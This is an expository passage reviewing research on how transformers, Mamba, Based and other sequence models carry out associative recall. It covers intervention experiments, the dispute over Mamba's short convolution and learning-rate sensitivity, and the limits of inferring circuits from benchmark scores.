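The Based architecture alternates short convolutions with linear attention. BaseConv is a minimal gated convolution from the *Zoology* paper, and H3 is an early state space model for language. H3 and BaseConv learned too little for us to conclude much about them from the test.

The transformer and Based both stored the association at the value, but Based used a convolution instead of a previous-token head. Mamba and DeltaNet also usually gave the right answer, but restoring the value had no effect in these models. Information was already at the query by the time it reached their second layer.

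Aryaman Arora and colleagues first describe this as "direct retrieval", a method that looked different from induction. They then repeated the test inside Mamba's layers, at the output of the short convolution. In nine of the ten Mamba models that had learned the task to any useful degree, the convolution moved the key's information to the *next key*. In "C 3 F 9", both C and 3 would then be available at F, and the state space part of the same layer could find the pair when C reappeared. The tenth model moved the key's information to the value, as a transformer does.

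The researchers therefore concluded that Mamba also performs induction, since it first joins the key to the value and then retrieves the value. Calling this induction is reasonable if the word means a procedure. Mamba matches C, gets from C to 3 through a shift at storage, and outputs 3. But it has no previous-token head, does everything in one layer, and usually stores the pair one position later than a transformer would. The first set of interventions did not reveal the similarity because they were made only between layers.

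#### When the pair is not adjacent

A convolution that covers four tokens can join a key to a neighbouring value but not to a distant one. To test recall over longer distances, Aryaman Arora and colleagues designed a second task, Associative Treecall, in which grammar rules generate the text. The network has to recall which symbol belongs to which in the resulting tree, and the number of symbols between them varies. In their example from ordinary language, "John had chicken and Mary had pork. The chicken was eaten by" should be followed by "John".

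Most architectures solved this task much as they had solved the first one. Mamba did best and no longer depended on its convolution. Without it, a Mamba model of width 256 still gave the right answer an average probability of 93.4%. It now stored the association at the value and retrieved it in the second layer, as transformers do. So even one architecture can use different mechanisms, depending on the task and the components available.

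### The dispute over Mamba's convolution

On ordinary associative recall, the same researchers found that Mamba failed almost completely without its convolution. Performance jumped when they widened the filter from one token to two, the smallest width that includes the previous token. By contrast, Okpekpe and Orvieto found that removing the convolution had almost no effect, with their one-layer Mamba scoring 99% on MQAR with it and 98% without it.

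They think such disagreements come mainly from training. In more than 3,000 training runs, transformers learned recall at a wide range of learning rates (the size of each adjustment to the weights). Mamba and Hyena often scored near zero at most rates and almost perfectly in a narrow range that a coarse search could miss. Aryaman Arora and colleagues had also tried a range of rates, but perhaps not the ones that a Mamba without a convolution needs.

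Boesch and Wee (2026), in *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, tested the effect of the convolution by switching it on and off while keeping the memory size the same. With 32 pairs and one learning rate for all models, adding a convolution raised the accuracy of a network with a gated delta rule from 51.8% to 98.3%. When they chose the best learning rate for each version, the gap narrowed, with accuracies of 87.0% without the convolution and 99.9% with it. In their version of Mamba-2, a later Mamba design, the convolution raised accuracy from 15.1% to 59.2%, and the version without it did not exceed 17.2% at any learning rate they tried.

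These results partly support both sides, because a better learning rate can replace much of the convolution's benefit in one architecture but almost none in another. The paper is a preliminary preprint about very small networks, and its Mamba-2 implementation trains less well than the official one. At four times the width, every network solved every version of the recall test, so a large enough memory may also hide the convolution's benefit.

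If Mamba can do without the convolution, something else must connect each key to its value. Its state changes according to

Z_i = A_i Z_(i−1) + B_i X_i

where X_i is the current input, Z_i is the state, and the matrices A_i and B_i depend on the current input. When a value arrives, A_i can change what the state holds about the preceding key, so the state can come to depend on both. This may be how Mamba links them, but Okpekpe and Orvieto measured accuracy and prediction error, which can't confirm it.

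They do compare the error curves with the sudden drop that accompanies induction heads in transformers. Hyena's error fell smoothly, while Mamba's dropped suddenly. So did the one-layer transformer's, but without any gain in accuracy, and they suggest that training was pushing it toward forming induction heads. A simpler reading is that a sudden drop isn't specific to induction heads, since this network never learned to recall the pairs.

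### The same circuit with different predictions

The network in *Latest Exact Match Attention* (Brösamle, 2026) almost certainly contains the circuit, but the circuit behaves differently there. Each attention head turns every query and key into a string of 1s and −1s. It then attends only to the most recent position whose key is identical to the query, and retrieves nothing if no key matches.

He trained two-layer models with one head per layer on sequences of eight pairs, and they recalled associations almost perfectly from sequences of up to 4,096 pairs. Because a head attends to at most one position, its attention pattern shows exactly where the information comes from. In the example he plots, the first layer copies each key to the position of its value, and the second layer uses that copy to find the value when the key appears again. An ordinary softmax transformer did the same but also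 spread some attention over other tokens.

Brösamle's model and the softmax transformer differ when a key has had more than one value. After "A 4 … A 7 … A", Brösamle's model predicts 7, the most recent value, because its attention rule excludes earlier matches. The softmax transformer and a network with a gated delta rule both divide their predictions between 4 and 7, even though the gated delta rule could in principle overwrite the old value. None of the models was trained on repeated keys, so this tested what the circuit implies. The difference doesn't appear in the usual recall task, because each key has only one value.

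Sanford and colleagues' definition requires the most recent successor, so Brösamle's model would satisfy it on such a text, unlike a softmax head that divides its attention. Their bound doesn't depend on this detail because the sequences in the proof contain only one earlier "?".

### What a score can establish about an older system

A high score on new random pairs shows that a network has stored a link between each key and its value and can find the right one later, but not where the link is or what created it. In the modern comparisons, an attention head, a convolution and possibly a recurrent state could each make the link, and the scores were often close.

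How much we can infer about a network's circuit from its score also depends on the test. Ba and colleagues' network could find the right digit without representing order, but the Neural Turing Machine had to return the item that came next. That requires some way to move from one item to the next, which could be a built-in shift, a stored label or a link between memory rows.

Low scores are also hard to interpret, because a network may fail at a task that its architecture can learn. Boesch and Wee trained a network that at first could not retrieve four pairs from among distracting tokens. They then used a curriculum, a planned choice of training examples, to vary the distance between the pairs and the query, and the same architecture went from 2.1% accuracy to 100%. Seven of ten training runs succeeded with the curriculum, compared with one of ten without it. The LSTM that failed at associative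 recall in 2014 may therefore have been harder to train than the Neural Turing Machine, rather than incapable of the task.

The method that Aryaman Arora and colleagues used could answer some of these questions for the older systems. In a Neural Turing Machine, an experimenter could replace item 2 while the network reads the list, then ask which item followed the original item 2, and recall should fail. If the 2014 explanation is right, restoring only the memory row that held the original item's code should bring back item 3 as the answer. In the fast-weight network, the hidden state affects both the memory matrix and the next hidden state, so the experimenter would have to restore only what the network wrote to the matrix after reading the digit.
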